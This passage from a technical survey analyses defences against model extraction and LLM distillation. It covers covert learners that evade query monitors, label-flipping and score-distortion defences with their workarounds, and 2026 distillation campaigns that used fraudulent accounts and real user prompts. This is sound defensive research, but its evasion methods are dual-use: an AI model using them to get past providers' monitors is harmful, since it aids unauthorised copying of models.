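When the strings are truly random, the queries are random too. The monitor is facing an honest client and cuts it off with probability at most α. When the strings are masks, the monitor is facing the covert learner and cuts it off with probability 1 − p. The test therefore separates the two cases by at least 1 − p − α. If LPN is hard, this margin is at most some negligible quantity ν, so

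p ≥ 1 − α − ν.

The attack can fail only if the monitor cuts the learner off or the learner makes a mistake. Its probability of success is therefore at least 1 − α − δ − ν. The soundness error β cannot be smaller than this, which gives

α + β ≥ 1 − δ − ν.

For models that anyone can learn from random examples, completeness alone gives almost the same bound, α + β ≥ 1 − δ. Covert Learning extends the bound to models that are hard to learn from random examples. If α and δ are both 1%, the attacker's success rate is at least 98%, minus a negligible amount.

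The test has to run in polynomial time, so the argument applies only to efficient monitors and to models that can be evaluated quickly. It does not otherwise depend on how the monitor works. The covert learner does not need to know the monitor's code and sends the same kind of queries to every service, so keeping the monitor secret or changing it every week would not help.

Of the four premises in the security proof, only simulation fails against a covert learner. The other three can all hold, since the monitor can be complete, no efficient test can distinguish the covert learner's queries from random inputs, and the class can be hard to learn from random examples. Simulation fails because a PAC learner that receives random inputs doesn't have the secret that the covert learner uses to interpret the answers. No other reduction could repair the proof for a class with a covert learner, because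 the defence is insecure for that class.

#### How firmly the theorem rests on LPN

For noisy parities, every step of the derivation holds. No efficient monitor protects this model, and that hardly depends on whether LPN is hard. If LPN is hard, the covert learner gets past the monitor. If an efficient algorithm solves LPN, a monitor could use it to recognise the masks, but an attacker could also use it to recover k from the random examples that every honest client receives. Few companies would sell a noisy parity, but the example refutes any general theorem that derives soundness from completeness, undetectable queries and hardness.

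For decision trees, the conclusion is only as reliable as the covert learner it depends on. Because of the gap, Karchmer's theorem needs a different tree algorithm from the one printed in September 2021. An owner cannot treat the gap as a defence, because proving a monitor sound for small trees would require showing that no covert learner for them exists, and nobody has shown that.

Even with a working algorithm, the theorem would apply to growing families of services and would not settle the claim for a particular one. The 20-question service has a tree with about a million leaves. To copy it with 5% error, the tree algorithm would send more than 10^30 queries with the settings that Canetti and Karchmer give, while the claim for that service limits every client to 100,000. The family could therefore be insecure in the theorem's sense even if the numerical claim were true, because a polynomial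 number of queries can be far more than any service could answer.

### Clients whose inputs are not uniform

The theorem for trees treats clients as honest if they send uniformly random inputs. It still applies if the owner also serves other kinds of client, such as lenders who vary one application to see what would change the decision, because the monitor must still serve the uniform clients and the covert learner can still pass for one of them. But few real clients send uniformly random inputs, which would answer each question "yes" half the time.

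Karchmer therefore extended Covert Learning to what Binnendyk and colleagues call concise product distributions. In these distributions, the answers to different questions are independent, and each question's probability of a "yes" is a fraction with denominator 2^b for some constant b. For example, 3/4 qualifies with b = 2. 1/3 does not qualify, but it can be approximated by 341/1024, which has b = 10.

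The extension applies the learner to coin tosses in place of answers. Suppose clients answer "yes" to each of n questions with probability 3/4, and let S be the sampler that makes such a form x from two fair coins per question. Let g(r) = f(S(r)) be the function that turns a string r of 2n coins into the model's label. The argument then has three steps:

1. The covert learner learns g, whose inputs are uniform. Whenever it wants the value of g at some r, it sends S(r) to the service.
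2. The learner's choices of r look like uniform coins to any efficient observer, so the forms S(r) look like honest clients' forms. If a monitor could distinguish the forms, it could also distinguish the coins by applying S to them first.
3. To predict the model's label for a new form x, the copy picks coins r at random from those that produce x, and evaluates the learned version of g at r.

Binnendyk and colleagues prove that if the learned function is wrong on at most a fraction ε/2 of coin strings, and the procedure for finding coins is within statistical distance ε/2 of perfect, then the copy is wrong on at most a fraction ε of forms. For a concise product distribution, finding the coins is easy because the copy can handle each question separately.

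Karchmer's extension covers a smaller class of models, juntas with at most about log n relevant inputs. A junta is a function that depends on only a few of its inputs, and it still depends on few inputs after the change to coins. If f depends on 20 questions and each answer uses two coins, g depends on at most 40 coins. A deep decision tree may grow much more, since each question in it becomes a small tree, with copies of the branches below.

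The extension matters only if the juntas remain hard to learn from random examples under the new distribution. When clients answer "yes" 75% of the time, the 20-question family is no longer hard to learn this way, so a monitor for it fails even without Covert Learning.

Most real questionnaires fall outside the extension because their answers depend on one another. People with high incomes, for example, tend to have larger mortgages. The same method could in principle work whenever the attacker can generate realistic inputs from coins and find coins that fit a given input. The function from coins to labels would also still have to belong to a class with a covert learner, and nobody has shown that typical commercial data meet this condition.

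### Ways around the theorem

An inefficient monitor might recognise the masks. In the parity example with n = 10,000, an honest query contains 10,000 random bits, but about 1,600 random bits determine each masked query once the monitor has seen the learner's other queries. A monitor with unlimited time could search for a sparse secret that explains the query, and honest queries would almost never have one. The search would take more than 10^55 steps with the simple attack on low-noise LPN.

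Shorter secrets are much easier to find. For a form with 1,000 questions, (log₂ n)² is about 100. If a mask used a 100-bit secret and a noise rate of 1/8, the rate in the algorithm for trees, the monitor would need about 600,000 attempts to find 100 noise-free equations. The search would take under 10^12 steps, which an ordinary computer could manage. The attacker could choose a longer secret, so the owner would have to compare how much work that adds for the attacker with how much it adds for the monitor.

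Stopping one covert learner would not make a monitor sound, however much computing power the monitor had. In the ElGamal example, a single, perfectly uniform query can reveal a model's secret. An attacker can also hide the queries it uses to learn juntas, without any computational assumption, if it has private labelled examples or a second account that the monitor examines separately.

If a class is hard to learn even with membership queries, it has no covert learner, because every covert learner is also a query learner. But models from such a class don't need a monitor.

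Other classes are easy to learn with queries but have no known covert learner. Vaikuntanathan and colleagues report that an algorithm can efficiently learn any ReLU network with one hidden layer from queries. The simplest method they describe searches for switching points along a line, so its inputs are often nearly identical and look nothing like random inputs. Karchmer's theorem does not rule out a monitor for these networks. But the owner would have to assume that no other extractor can learn them from random-looking queries, which is very close to the soundness claim the owner wanted to prove.

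#### False answers and narrower use

The theorem covers defences that return the model's true answer or nothing. A service could instead keep answering clients it suspects, but send them false answers. The same test limits this tactic, because an efficient monitor that falsified noticeably more answers for covert learners than for honest clients would again distinguish masks from random strings.

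Canetti and Karchmer study a related situation, which they call Covert Verifiable Learning. An intermediary can change the answers to the learner's queries, but the learner has some labelled examples of its own. The learner mixes the inputs from these examples with its masked queries. Since the intermediary cannot tell which are which, it cannot reliably falsify the useful answers without also giving wrong answers on inputs whose labels the learner already knows.

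A service can still alter the answers for everyone. Chandrasekaran and colleagues conclude that a service might have to sacrifice accuracy to prevent extraction. Honest clients would then get less accurate answers too.

The owner can also weaken completeness by serving fewer kinds of client. For example, a limit of one million queries per client would stop a single client from running the 1.4-billion-query attack on the noisy parity. But an attacker with 1,400 accounts could get around the limit, and pooling the accounts' records would not expose the attack, because the full list of queries looks random. The limit helps only if the owner can prevent one person from opening many accounts.

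Restricting the inputs themselves may work better. A lender who insists on signed records, for example, would reject masked queries. A service that classifies photographs could reject inputs that look like random noise. The known covert learners do not cover such services, so a soundness proof remains possible. The attacker might still buy signed records or generate realistic photographs, and the proof would need explicit assumptions about both. Honest clients could also no longer ask about hypothetical cases.

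### Later covert algorithms

Researchers have since looked for covert learners that need weaker assumptions. In *Locally Covert Learning*, Holmgren and Jawale (2023) distribute the queries among k servers and limit only what the pooled records of k − 1 servers can reveal. For any constant k, they give an efficient algorithm for learning Fourier-sparse functions, which have few non-zero Fourier coefficients. The models in the 20-question family are Fourier-sparse, since a function of 2 log₂ n inputs has at most n² non-zero coefficients.

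In model extraction, the servers correspond to accounts at one service, or to several services that host the same model. The result is a warning to an owner who examines accounts separately, but less so to one whose monitor combines all the records, because the guarantee does not cover what all k servers could learn together. Limiting what an observer learns about a function is also a different goal from passing for an honest client, since the monitor's owner already knows the function and only wants to know whether the client is extracting it.

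Anand, Caro and colleagues, including Karchmer, make this distinction explicit in *Covert Quantum Learning* (2025). They separate *target-covertness*, which hides the unknown object, from *strategy-covertness*, which hides what the learner is trying to find out. They point out that the 2021 model needs hardness assumptions and limits on the observer's computing power, and suggest this is one reason it has led to few new algorithms. Their own protocols avoid computational assumptions by giving the learner other advantages, such as a private source of information.

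A simple case from their paper uses parities without noise. Suppose a secret string has 1,000 bits. The learner obtains 990 independent random examples in public, each of which gives one linear equation. Ten bits remain undetermined, so 1,024 strings fit the equations. The learner then finds the right string with up to 1,024 private statistical queries, which return approximate averages. The observer sees only the public examples, so even with unlimited computing power it has at best a 1 in 1,024 chance of guessing the string.

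This protocol hides the string from an outsider, but the owner of a model already knows it. An extractor with private access to the model would also have less reason to fear a monitor. Strategy-covertness is closer to what an extractor needs. Anand and colleagues achieve it for quantum statistical queries, in which a learner asks for the average result of a measurement on a quantum state. Their learner requests random measurements that reveal almost nothing about which averages it wants, and computes those averages afterwards.

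They also show that a learner can keep the large advantage of quantum queries on two standard problems, Forrelation and Simon's problem, while hiding the target from certain observers. These protocols combine public quantum queries with private classical ones, and they restrict how the observer may interact with the quantum data. An ordinary prediction service doesn't accept quantum queries, so these results don't supply the missing step for decision trees or let an extractor attacking such a service avoid the LPN assumption.

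## Judging defences that alter answers or raise the cost of queries

Some defences fall outside Karchmer's theorem because they alter the answers for every client or make clients do extra work for each answer. Several have their own theorems. Before relying on one of these theorems, an owner has to check which attackers it covers, how it defines a copy and how much the defence burdens honest clients.

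### Flipping labels at random

In the simplest defence of this kind, the service returns the wrong label with a fixed probability ρ and tosses a new coin for every query. Chandrasekaran and colleagues prove that this does not stop extraction. They take any attack that needs q queries when the service tells the truth, and convert it into an attack on the noisy service. The new attacker sends each query r times and uses the most frequent label. By a Chernoff bound, which limits how far a series of coin tosses strays from its average, that label is wrong with probability at most e^(−r(1−2ρ)²/8). If r = 8·ln(q/δ)/(1−2ρ)², this probability is δ/q for each query, so the chance of any wrong label among the q queries is at most δ. The attack then needs

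8·q·ln(q/δ)/(1−2ρ)² queries in total.

For a fixed flip rate, the number of queries therefore grows only by a factor proportional to ln(q/δ), but the constants can be large. With q = 900, ρ = 0.4 and δ = 0.01, the formula gives about 2,300 repeats of each query, or about two million queries in total.

Algorithms designed for noisy labels need far fewer queries. Chandrasekaran and colleagues extracted a linear classifier with 64 inputs, trained on images of digits, using 900 unaltered answers, which would have cost $0.09 at Amazon's price. When the service flipped 40% of its labels, they needed 36,546 queries, or $3.65. The defence would add less than four dollars to the attacker's bill but nearly ruin the service for honest clients, since a client who asks once would get the wrong label 40% of the time.

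Higher flip rates do not give cryptographic security either. If the service answers correctly with probability 1/2 + 1/n, the attacker needs 2n²·ln(q/δ) repeats of each query, which is still polynomial. At a flip rate of exactly one half, the labels carry no information for attackers or legitimate users.

### Noise that repetition cannot remove

The repetition argument requires the service to decide independently at each repeat whether to flip the label, and to flip with probability below one half on every input. A service can prevent independent flips by storing its answers, or by using a pseudorandom function of the input to decide which labels to flip. Repeating a query then reveals nothing new. The service can also vary the flip rate by input, and wherever the rate exceeds one half, a majority vote converges to the wrong label.

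In 2014, Ibrahim Alabdulmohsin, Xin Gao and Xiangliang Zhang proposed defending linear classifiers with input-dependent noise. Their service learns a distribution of weight vectors that all classify the data well, and draws a new vector for each query. Almost all the vectors agree far from the decision boundary, so most honest clients notice little. The label is nearly random close to the boundary, where fast extraction algorithms send most of their queries. The ones that Chandrasekaran and colleagues tried could not recover the classifier.

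They then broke the defence with a slower method. The attacker sends random vectors of length 1, multiplies each by its label (+1 or −1) and adds up the results. Components perpendicular to the true weight vector cancel out, because they are equally likely to point either way. The component along the weight vector builds up, because each label is right more often than wrong, so the sum points roughly in the direction of the weights. The attacker needed up to about 10,000 queries to bring the copy's weight vector within a distance of 0.1 of the true one, and about ten million, or $1,000, to bring it within 0.001. The defence substantially raised the price of an accurate copy, but the number of queries is still polynomial.

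Varying the inputs also helps against a service that stores its answers and reuses them for repeated queries. The attack on noisy parities, for example, uses new random pairs of inputs for each vote, so it never needs to repeat a query.

A consistent alteration adds no more error to an attacker's copy than it imposes on honest clients, unless it also makes the service harder to learn. Suppose the altered service disagrees with the true model on 2% of honest clients' inputs. An attacker who copies the altered service with 1% error then has a copy of the true model with at most 3% error.

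Noise sometimes makes a model harder to learn, as in the learning parity with noise (LPN) problem. Pseudorandom errors could therefore protect a parity model against attackers who see only random examples, but not against attackers who choose their queries.

### ModelGuard and the uncertainty of scores

Many services return a confidence score for every class. *ModelGuard* (Tang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) distorts these scores without changing which class scores highest. A distortion budget between 0 and 2 limits the sum of the absolute changes in each answer. With a budget of 1, true scores of 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04 could become 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25.

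Their theorem limits how accurately an attacker can reconstruct the true scores. It uses entropy, a measure h of the uncertainty that remains after the attacker has seen the distorted scores. For a single score, the argument takes two steps. No estimate can have a mean squared error below the score's remaining variance v. Among all distributions with variance v, the normal distribution has the largest entropy, ½·ln(2πe·v), and therefore

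v ≥ e^(2h)/(2πe).

If the true score is uniformly distributed over an interval of width 0.2, then h = ln 0.2 and the bound is 0.0023, while the actual variance is 0.0033. For N answers with C scores each, the theorem gives a total expected squared error of at least (NC/2πe)·e^(2h/NC), where h is now the joint entropy of all NC scores.

This bound holds without a hardness assumption, even against an attacker with unlimited computing power. But it covers only the recovery of scores, and an attacker can ignore the scores and train on the labels, which always match the true model's. The theorem therefore gives no protection to a linear classifier or a small decision tree, both of which attackers can extract from labels.

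The bound on the scores is also weaker than it looks, because the formula uses the entropy of the returned scores alone, while an attacker also knows the inputs it sent. A linear classifier with 20 input features has 21 unknown numbers, which determine every score it returns. Once the attacker has more scores than unknowns, the true scores can no longer vary independently, so their joint entropy given the inputs is minus infinity and the bound is zero. Even without this problem, the scores in each answer add up to 1, so the calculation has to leave one of them out to give a bound above zero.

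The stronger version of the defence, ModelGuard-S, also returns some scores undistorted. It keeps a list of reference answers for each class and returns the first one whose distance from the true scores is within the budget. If there is none, it adds the true scores to the list and returns them. If each client has a separate list, a client knows that any set of scores it has not seen before is exact. A quantity that the attacker knows exactly has an entropy of minus infinity, so the bound for the complete list of answers is again zero. A useful bound would have to cover only the distorted answers.

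ModelGuard-S handles repeated queries well because it returns the first matching reference, so its answer to a given query never changes. A service that returned the nearest reference could change its answer as its list of references grew. When Tang and colleagues sent the same 50,000 queries twice to such a service, 2,335 answers changed for a model with 256 classes. Averaging the two answers in those cases reduced the error in the recovered scores by about a third.

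The experiments also included an attacker that knows the defence. This attacker applies the distortion to many possible sets of scores and averages the sets that would have produced the answer it received. The table gives the accuracy of the best copy from any tested attack.

| Data set | No defence | Labels only | ModelGuard-W | ModelGuard-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech256 (objects) | 83.0% | 75.8% | 80.8% | 75.2% |
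| CUB200 (birds) | 71.3% | 53.3% | 67.7% | 55.6% |
| CIFAR100 (100 classes) | 66.0% | 61.2% | 62.5% | 59.7% |
| CIFAR10 (10 classes) | 87.9% | 86.2% | 85.6% | 85.4% |

ModelGuard-W assumes that attackers treat the distorted scores as accurate. Such attackers' copies of the Caltech256 model reached only 56%, but the copy made by an attacker who knew the defence reached 80.8%. ModelGuard-S protected the models about as well as returning no scores.

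Honest clients who use only the label are unaffected, but those who use the scores to detect unfamiliar inputs lose some accuracy. This accuracy can be measured as the probability that a detector ranks a random unfamiliar input as more suspicious than a random familiar one. The probability stayed at 0.8 or above for budgets up to 0.75, and was 0.5 with labels alone, the same as guessing.

### Model Privacy and attack-specific noise

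*Model Privacy* uses statistical analysis to weigh the error in the attacker's copy against the distortion that honest clients accept. It stresses that an effective distortion needs a structure suited to the attack.

Suppose a service returns a number and adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. An attacker who can average 10,000 answers reduces the noise to 0.001. If the service instead adds 0.1 to every answer in some region of inputs, averaging does not remove the error, although honest clients still get a mean squared error of 0.01 there. A distortion can also exploit the attacker's learning method. If the attacker fits a polynomial and chooses its degree from the data, a small ripple in the answers might make them choose the wrong degree.

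A guarantee of this kind depends on how the attacker learns. A security proof has to cover an attacker who knows about the ripple and either subtracts it or uses another method. The owner would therefore need to show that every efficient method fails, which a statistical analysis of one method cannot do.

### Proof of work

Dziedzic, Kaleem and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work*, leave the answers unchanged but require the client to solve a computational puzzle before it can read one. Typically, the client must find a number that, when combined with a given string and hashed, gives an output starting with k zeros. Hash outputs look random, so the client needs about 2^k attempts, while the service can check the solution with one. The service uses tools from differential privacy to estimate how much the queries reveal about the model,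 and makes the puzzles harder as that estimate rises. Attackers needed up to 100 times as much computation, and ordinary users up to about twice as much.

The defence depends on nobody having a shortcut for the puzzles. Even without a shortcut, an attacker who does the work receives every answer, so the defence does not bound any extractor's success. An attack that took n³ steps now takes at most 100n³, which is still polynomial, so the defence does not give cryptographic security. When an attacker has to search every key of a cipher, each extra key bit doubles the work, so adding seven bits increases the work by more than a factor of 100.

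A constant factor can still deter an attacker on a budget. Suppose an attack uses 50,000 queries and each takes 0.1 seconds of computing. A factor of 100 increases the total from 83 minutes to almost six days. But if a rented machine costs five cents an hour, the attacker pays about seven dollars, and 100 machines would finish in 83 minutes. The defence works better when each puzzle is expensive to solve or the model is barely worth copying.

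The service also has to decide whom to charge more. An attacker who sends the same inputs as honest clients is charged the same as they are, so extracting a model that is easy to learn from random examples costs at most about twice as much. For noisy parities, if LPN is hard, an efficient pricing rule cannot charge a covert learner noticeably more than honest clients, just as an efficient monitor cannot detect one. Tang and colleagues point out that several attackers can also divide the queries among themselves to get around defences that track each client.

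### QUEEN's PAC bound

*QUEEN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) combines a monitor with false answers. The service maps each query to a point in a plane, where the training data for each class form a cluster. It treats queries near the centre of a cluster as the most informative and records what share of the cluster a client has covered. When that share passes a threshold, the service starts sending false scores for that class.

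To choose the threshold, Chen and colleagues cite PAC learning theory. They state that an attacker's copy cannot do better than error ε, except with probability δ, as long as the number of honest answers is at most

ln(2/δ)/(2ε²).

For ε = δ = 0.05, the limit is 738 answers. The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality: if someone tests a function on m independent random inputs, the measured error differs from the true error by more than ε with probability at most 2e^(−2mε²). So 738 random inputs are enough to measure a function's error to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence.

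The proof does not show that an attacker needs 738 answers to make a good copy, because it treats the number of examples sufficient for one task as the number necessary for another. Ten queries can locate a threshold on a line to within 0.001, and Chandrasekaran and colleagues used 400 to extract a linear classifier for breast cancer data almost exactly. Hoeffding's inequality also applies only to a function chosen before the test inputs are drawn, whereas an attacker chooses the copy after seeing the answers. The theorem therefore sets no minimum number of queries for any extractor, efficient or not.

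A valid lower bound would have to depend on the class of models, but Chen and colleagues' formula does not include it. Each yes/no answer can at best halve the number of candidate models. If the owner draws the model from 2^1000 functions that all differ widely from one another, an attacker needs about 1,000 yes/no answers to have a good chance of copying it. Even a valid bound would not apply directly to QUEEN's monitor, because the monitor does not count every honest answer. Until a client reaches the threshold, a query that is close to an earlier one gets true scores and adds nothing to the record.

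Another of the paper's theorems concerns how the false scores reverse the copy's training steps. With the usual cross-entropy loss, each training step depends on the difference between the copy's current scores and the target scores. Suppose the true scores are 0.9 and 0.1, and the copy currently gives 0.6 and 0.4. The service doubles the copy's scores and subtracts the true ones, which gives 0.3 and 0.7. The copy should have raised its first score by 0.3, but the false target is 0.3 below that score, so the training step goes in exactly the wrong direction.

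This calculation is correct if the service knows the copy's current scores. In practice the service estimates them by training its own models, and the attacker can use a different model or training method. The formula can also give impossible scores. If the copy's first score is 0.2 and the true one is 0.9, the false score would be −0.5, so the service has to substitute valid scores that point in a similar direction.

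In the experiments, the defence's effect depended heavily on the attacker's method. On CIFAR10, an attacker who trained directly on the false scores obtained a copy with 10% accuracy, the same as guessing among ten classes. An attacker who used only the labels reached 81.2%, and the best attack reached 84.2%, compared with 87.4% without the defence. The service's own accuracy fell from 92.7% to 90.0%, so honest clients lost almost as much accuracy as the best attacker. The trade-off was better on CUB200, where the best copy's accuracy fell from 80.8% to 70.2% and the service's from 82.4% to 80.7%. A third theorem in *QUEEN* restates ModelGuard's entropy bound and has the same limits.

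### The NP-hardness of extraction through bias probes

The fairness auditor in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* receives differences between predictions, not the predictions themselves. With two groups, the auditor sends one person from each group and receives the difference between their predictions, which is 1, 0 or −1. The auditor learns a function, called the bias probe, that predicts these differences. The paper's NP-hardness theorem concerns recovering the model from such a probe.

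The proof is a reduction from Minimum Test Cover, where each test picks out some of the items. Each test corresponds to two hypothetical people, a and b. The model that represents an item always accepts a, and accepts b unless the test picks out that item. The difference between the two predictions is therefore 1 if the test picks out the item and 0 otherwise. Suppose one test picks out items 1 and 2, and another picks out items 2 and 3. The differences for the three models are then (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1), so two queries tell the models apart.

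The reduction is correct, but worst-case hardness of finding the smallest set of queries does not give an owner average-case hardness. An attacker can also get around this hardness without sending every query on the list, by repeatedly picking the query that separates the most pairs of models not yet separated. For 1,000 models, this procedure finds a sufficient set at most 15 times as large as the smallest one, in polynomial time.

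The theorem also requires the attacker to identify the model exactly. The paper measures leakage by the number of candidates that remain, so an audit that reduces 1,000 candidates to 20 reveals log₂(1000/20), or about 5.6 bits. If each of the 20 agrees with the owner's model on 99% of inputs, the attacker can use any of them as a copy.

For some classes, the differences reveal the model completely. For example, a linear classifier without a constant term accepts an input x if the weighted sum of its coordinates is positive. Except on the boundary, it accepts exactly one of x and −x, so the difference between the two predictions reveals the label of x. The paper notes this and, in its two-dimensional example, allows x to be paired only with the same vector turned by 90 degrees.

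Even this restriction does not protect the classifier. As x goes round the circle, the difference is 1, then 0, then −1, then 0 again, each for a quarter of the directions. The borders between these quarters give the direction of the weights. Two queries can identify the quarter that contains that direction, and each further query can halve the range. After 12 queries, the attacker knows the direction to within 0.09 degrees and has a copy that errs on at most 0.05% of directions. An attacker who received ordinary labels would also need 12 queries.

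## Applying the theory to deployed language models

Companies that sell access to large language models face a looser form of model extraction called distillation, in which a developer sends prompts to a strong model and trains another model on the responses. Developers often distil their own models to make cheaper versions, but providers' terms of service forbid competitors from doing so. A proof of security for such a service would have to cover attackers who want useful training data and do not need an exact copy of the model.

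### The distillation campaigns of 2026

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. The total was more than 16 million, an average of only about 670 per account.

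The companies mainly wanted skills in coding, tool use and reasoning. DeepSeek prompted Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers and to grade answers against a rubric. These grades provide the reward signal for reinforcement learning. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

Some of the evidence came from the prompts. A prompt asking for an expert data analyst's help is harmless on its own, but Anthropic received variations of it tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Other evidence came from IP addresses, shared payment methods, synchronised timing and request metadata. Some of the metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Resellers made detection harder by mixing distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent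 accounts at once.

Anthropic later made larger accusations. *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported the first against Alibaba in June. *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (Internazionale, 2026) reported that in September Anthropic attributed 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, which did not immediately respond to a request for comment. The traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or about 860 per account. CyberScoop reported that Anthropic had by then accused seven Chinese laboratories.

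US agencies made similar accusations that month. A joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) names six Chinese companies and lists Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok among the targets. It describes software that switches to another access route when a provider blocks one, and quality checks for signs of a defence in the responses.

### Where the theory and the service differ

A long response can reveal thousands of bits, compared with at most one for a yes/no label, and may explain how the model reached its answer. Such explanations can make a model easy to learn even if it is hard to learn from labels alone, which would undermine the proof. If the 20-question service listed the questions it had checked and how it combined them, a single response would reveal the whole model. A proof would therefore need a class that stays hard to learn when every example comes with a worked solution. Longer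 answers do not weaken Karchmer's impossibility theorem, because a covert learner can read the label and ignore the rest. Language models also generate text partly at random, so the target is a probability distribution rather than a function, as in the extraction theorem for low-rank language models.

Completeness requires a distribution D of honest inputs, and there is no agreed D for a general-purpose model. Programmers, students and businesses send very different prompts, and a new product can change the mixture within days. A proof has to specify D because its premises about completeness, detection and hardness all refer to it. Karchmer's theorem does not apply as stated, because it concerns simple functions of independent random bits, and a provider could reject such inputs without losing many customers.

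An easier way for attackers to look honest is to send real users' prompts. According to Internazionale, Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek did this by routing live customer conversations through Claude. A monitor that accepts ordinary chatbot conversations is unlikely to reject these. In terms of the reduction, such an attacker learns from random examples, so only the difficulty of learning from them could stop it.

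Attackers can also spread their queries across many accounts. A limit of 1,000 exchanges per account would not have affected the average account in the February campaigns, so a useful theorem has to bound an attacker's total queries. Karchmer's theorem still holds with a total bound, because pooling the accounts' records does not expose a covert learner. But the theorem covers only monitors that examine queries, and a provider of a deployed model also has payment records and IP addresses, which masking the queries does not hide. A guarantee based on that evidence would need an assumption about how many identities an attacker can obtain, and that assumption cannot be derived from a learning problem.

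PAC learning assumes that the learner starts with only a description of the class, but a rival company already has a capable model. If that model gives the same answers as the provider's on 90% of prompts, the rival has a copy with 10% error before sending a query. A security proof would have to show that the remaining differences are hard to learn for someone who already has the rival's model, and none of the standard assumptions concerns such differences. A theorem that no defence can work still holds, because an attacker can ignore any extra knowledge it has.

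The attacker's goal also differs from making an accurate copy. A company that distils coding skill wants programs that work, and two working programs may have hardly a line in common. A suitable soundness condition could compare the attacker's final model with the best one it could have built without the service, using the same computing power. The defence would be sound if the attacker's model rarely scored more than, say, two percentage points higher on a chosen set of tasks. Preventing accurate copies would not be enough, because a model can be a poor copy and still gain a useful skill. Many tasks also lack the secret that a reduction needs. The right answer to an arithmetic problem, for example, does not depend on who trained the model. An impossibility theorem for preventing copies still carries over to skills, because an attacker that can obtain an accurate copy of a better model can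 also obtain most of that model's advantage.

### Testing defences that change the responses

Providers can also try to make responses less useful for training. *DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) tested nine versions of this idea with Qwen3-14B as the provider's model and the smaller Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the student, the model that the attacker trains. The attacker sent each of 10,000 prompts once (3,000 in mathematics, 3,000 in programming and 4,000 open-ended requests) and trained the student on every response.

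The defences paraphrased the responses, replaced some with plausible wrong answers, cut them short or removed the reasoning. The table gives the strongest version of each. An AI judge scored conversation from 1 to 10, and the last column gives the accuracy that honest clients would get in mathematics.

| Defence | Student's mathematics | Student's coding | Student's conversation | Service's mathematics |
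|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 91.5% | 8.20 | 78.4% |
| Paraphrasing | 69.4% | 90.2% | 8.41 | 72% |
| Wrong answers to 30% of prompts | 66.6% | 93.9% | 7.63 | 60% |
| Cut at 512 tokens | 64.4% | 93.3% | 8.10 | 68% |
| Reasoning removed | 31.4% | 93.9% | 7.74 | 12.6% |

No defence worked on all three benchmarks. Removing the reasoning was the only defence with a large effect, and only in mathematics, where it hurt honest clients more than the attacker. Training on those responses also left the student worse at mathematics than before, so a sensible attacker would discard them and keep the original student. The small differences in coding mean little, since a gap of 2.4 points is only four of the test's 164 problems.

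The experiment has two weaknesses. The student was already capable, so some defences may appear to fail because it had little left to learn from the provider's model. The attacker also did not try to get around the defences. As Jiang points out, a cleverer attacker could check answers and discard the wrong ones, so leaving out such attacks can only overstate the protection.

### Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling

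Three other 2026 defences come with theorems. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026) proposes LADS, a defence against attackers with many accounts. A language model uses random numbers to choose its words, and the same prompt with the same random numbers gives the same response. LADS sorts prompts into buckets by meaning and derives the random numbers from the bucket and how many times the account has sent prompts in that bucket.

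A single account never receives the same random numbers twice, so its responses have the same distribution as before. But if two accounts each send their third prompt in the same bucket, they share random numbers and tend to get similar responses. An attacker who combines the accounts' data therefore gets less variety than the same number of independent responses would provide.

The first theorem covers a generator that takes no prompts. If an attacker makes T requests from each of K accounts, every account receives the same T outputs. An attacker who makes 20,000 requests from each of 50 accounts pays for a million outputs but gets only 20,000 different ones. The theorem bounds the gap between a student's average loss on its training data and its expected loss on new data. For many classes of model, this bound is proportional to 1/√n for n independent examples. Reducing n from KT to T therefore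 makes the bound √K times larger, or about seven times larger with 50 accounts.

A security proof needs a lower bound on the error of every efficient attacker. A larger upper bound does not prove that the error is larger. Diao and colleagues reply that bounds of this form are tight up to constant factors, but a particular attacker can still do much better than the bound.

The second theorem accounts for prompts. If the attacker's prompts fall into N buckets, the bound depends on NT examples, plus terms for the variation within each bucket. The theorem assumes that responses change smoothly with the prompt, which is doubtful for text, where one different word early on can change everything after it.

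The theorem also indicates harm only when the number of buckets, N, is much smaller than the number of accounts, K. In the paper's image experiment, grouping the 1,000 ImageNet classes in fours makes 250 buckets, while the attacker has 50 accounts. NT is then 5 million, more than the million images the attacker requested, so the theorem does not explain the damage the paper measured.

Both theorems concern a student that weights every response equally. An attacker can also change how it collects the data, for example by giving each account its own topic so that no two accounts use the same bucket. All the responses would then be independent, because LADS guarantees independence within each account. Diao and colleagues acknowledge that attackers might work out the buckets and that the difficulty of doing so is not a formal guarantee.

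In tests on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, ordinary distillation raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 43.6% to 73.4%. With the LADS defence, accuracy rose only to 62.7%, which removed about a third of the gain.

### The Distillation Game

In *The Distillation Game*, Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) consider a student that concentrates on the most useful responses. They assign each prompt x and response y a value v(x, y) for how much training on that pair would help the student. The provider may change its response probabilities up to a fixed limit, measured by relative entropy. The student may then reweight the responses within a limit of its own.

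The paper's main theorem gives each side's best reply to the other. The student should multiply the weight of each response by e^(ηv), and the provider should multiply its probability by e^(−λv), where v is the response's value and the budgets determine η and λ. For example, suppose half the responses have value 1 and the rest have value 0. With λ = 1, the provider reduces the share of value-1 responses from 50% to 27%. A student with η = 2 then raises those responses' share of the training weight to 73%.

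These formulas are optimal for the chosen value function and budgets, but they do not limit what a student can learn, because the value function only estimates usefulness. The theorem also covers only students that reweight the responses they have, not those that send more prompts or rewrite the answers.

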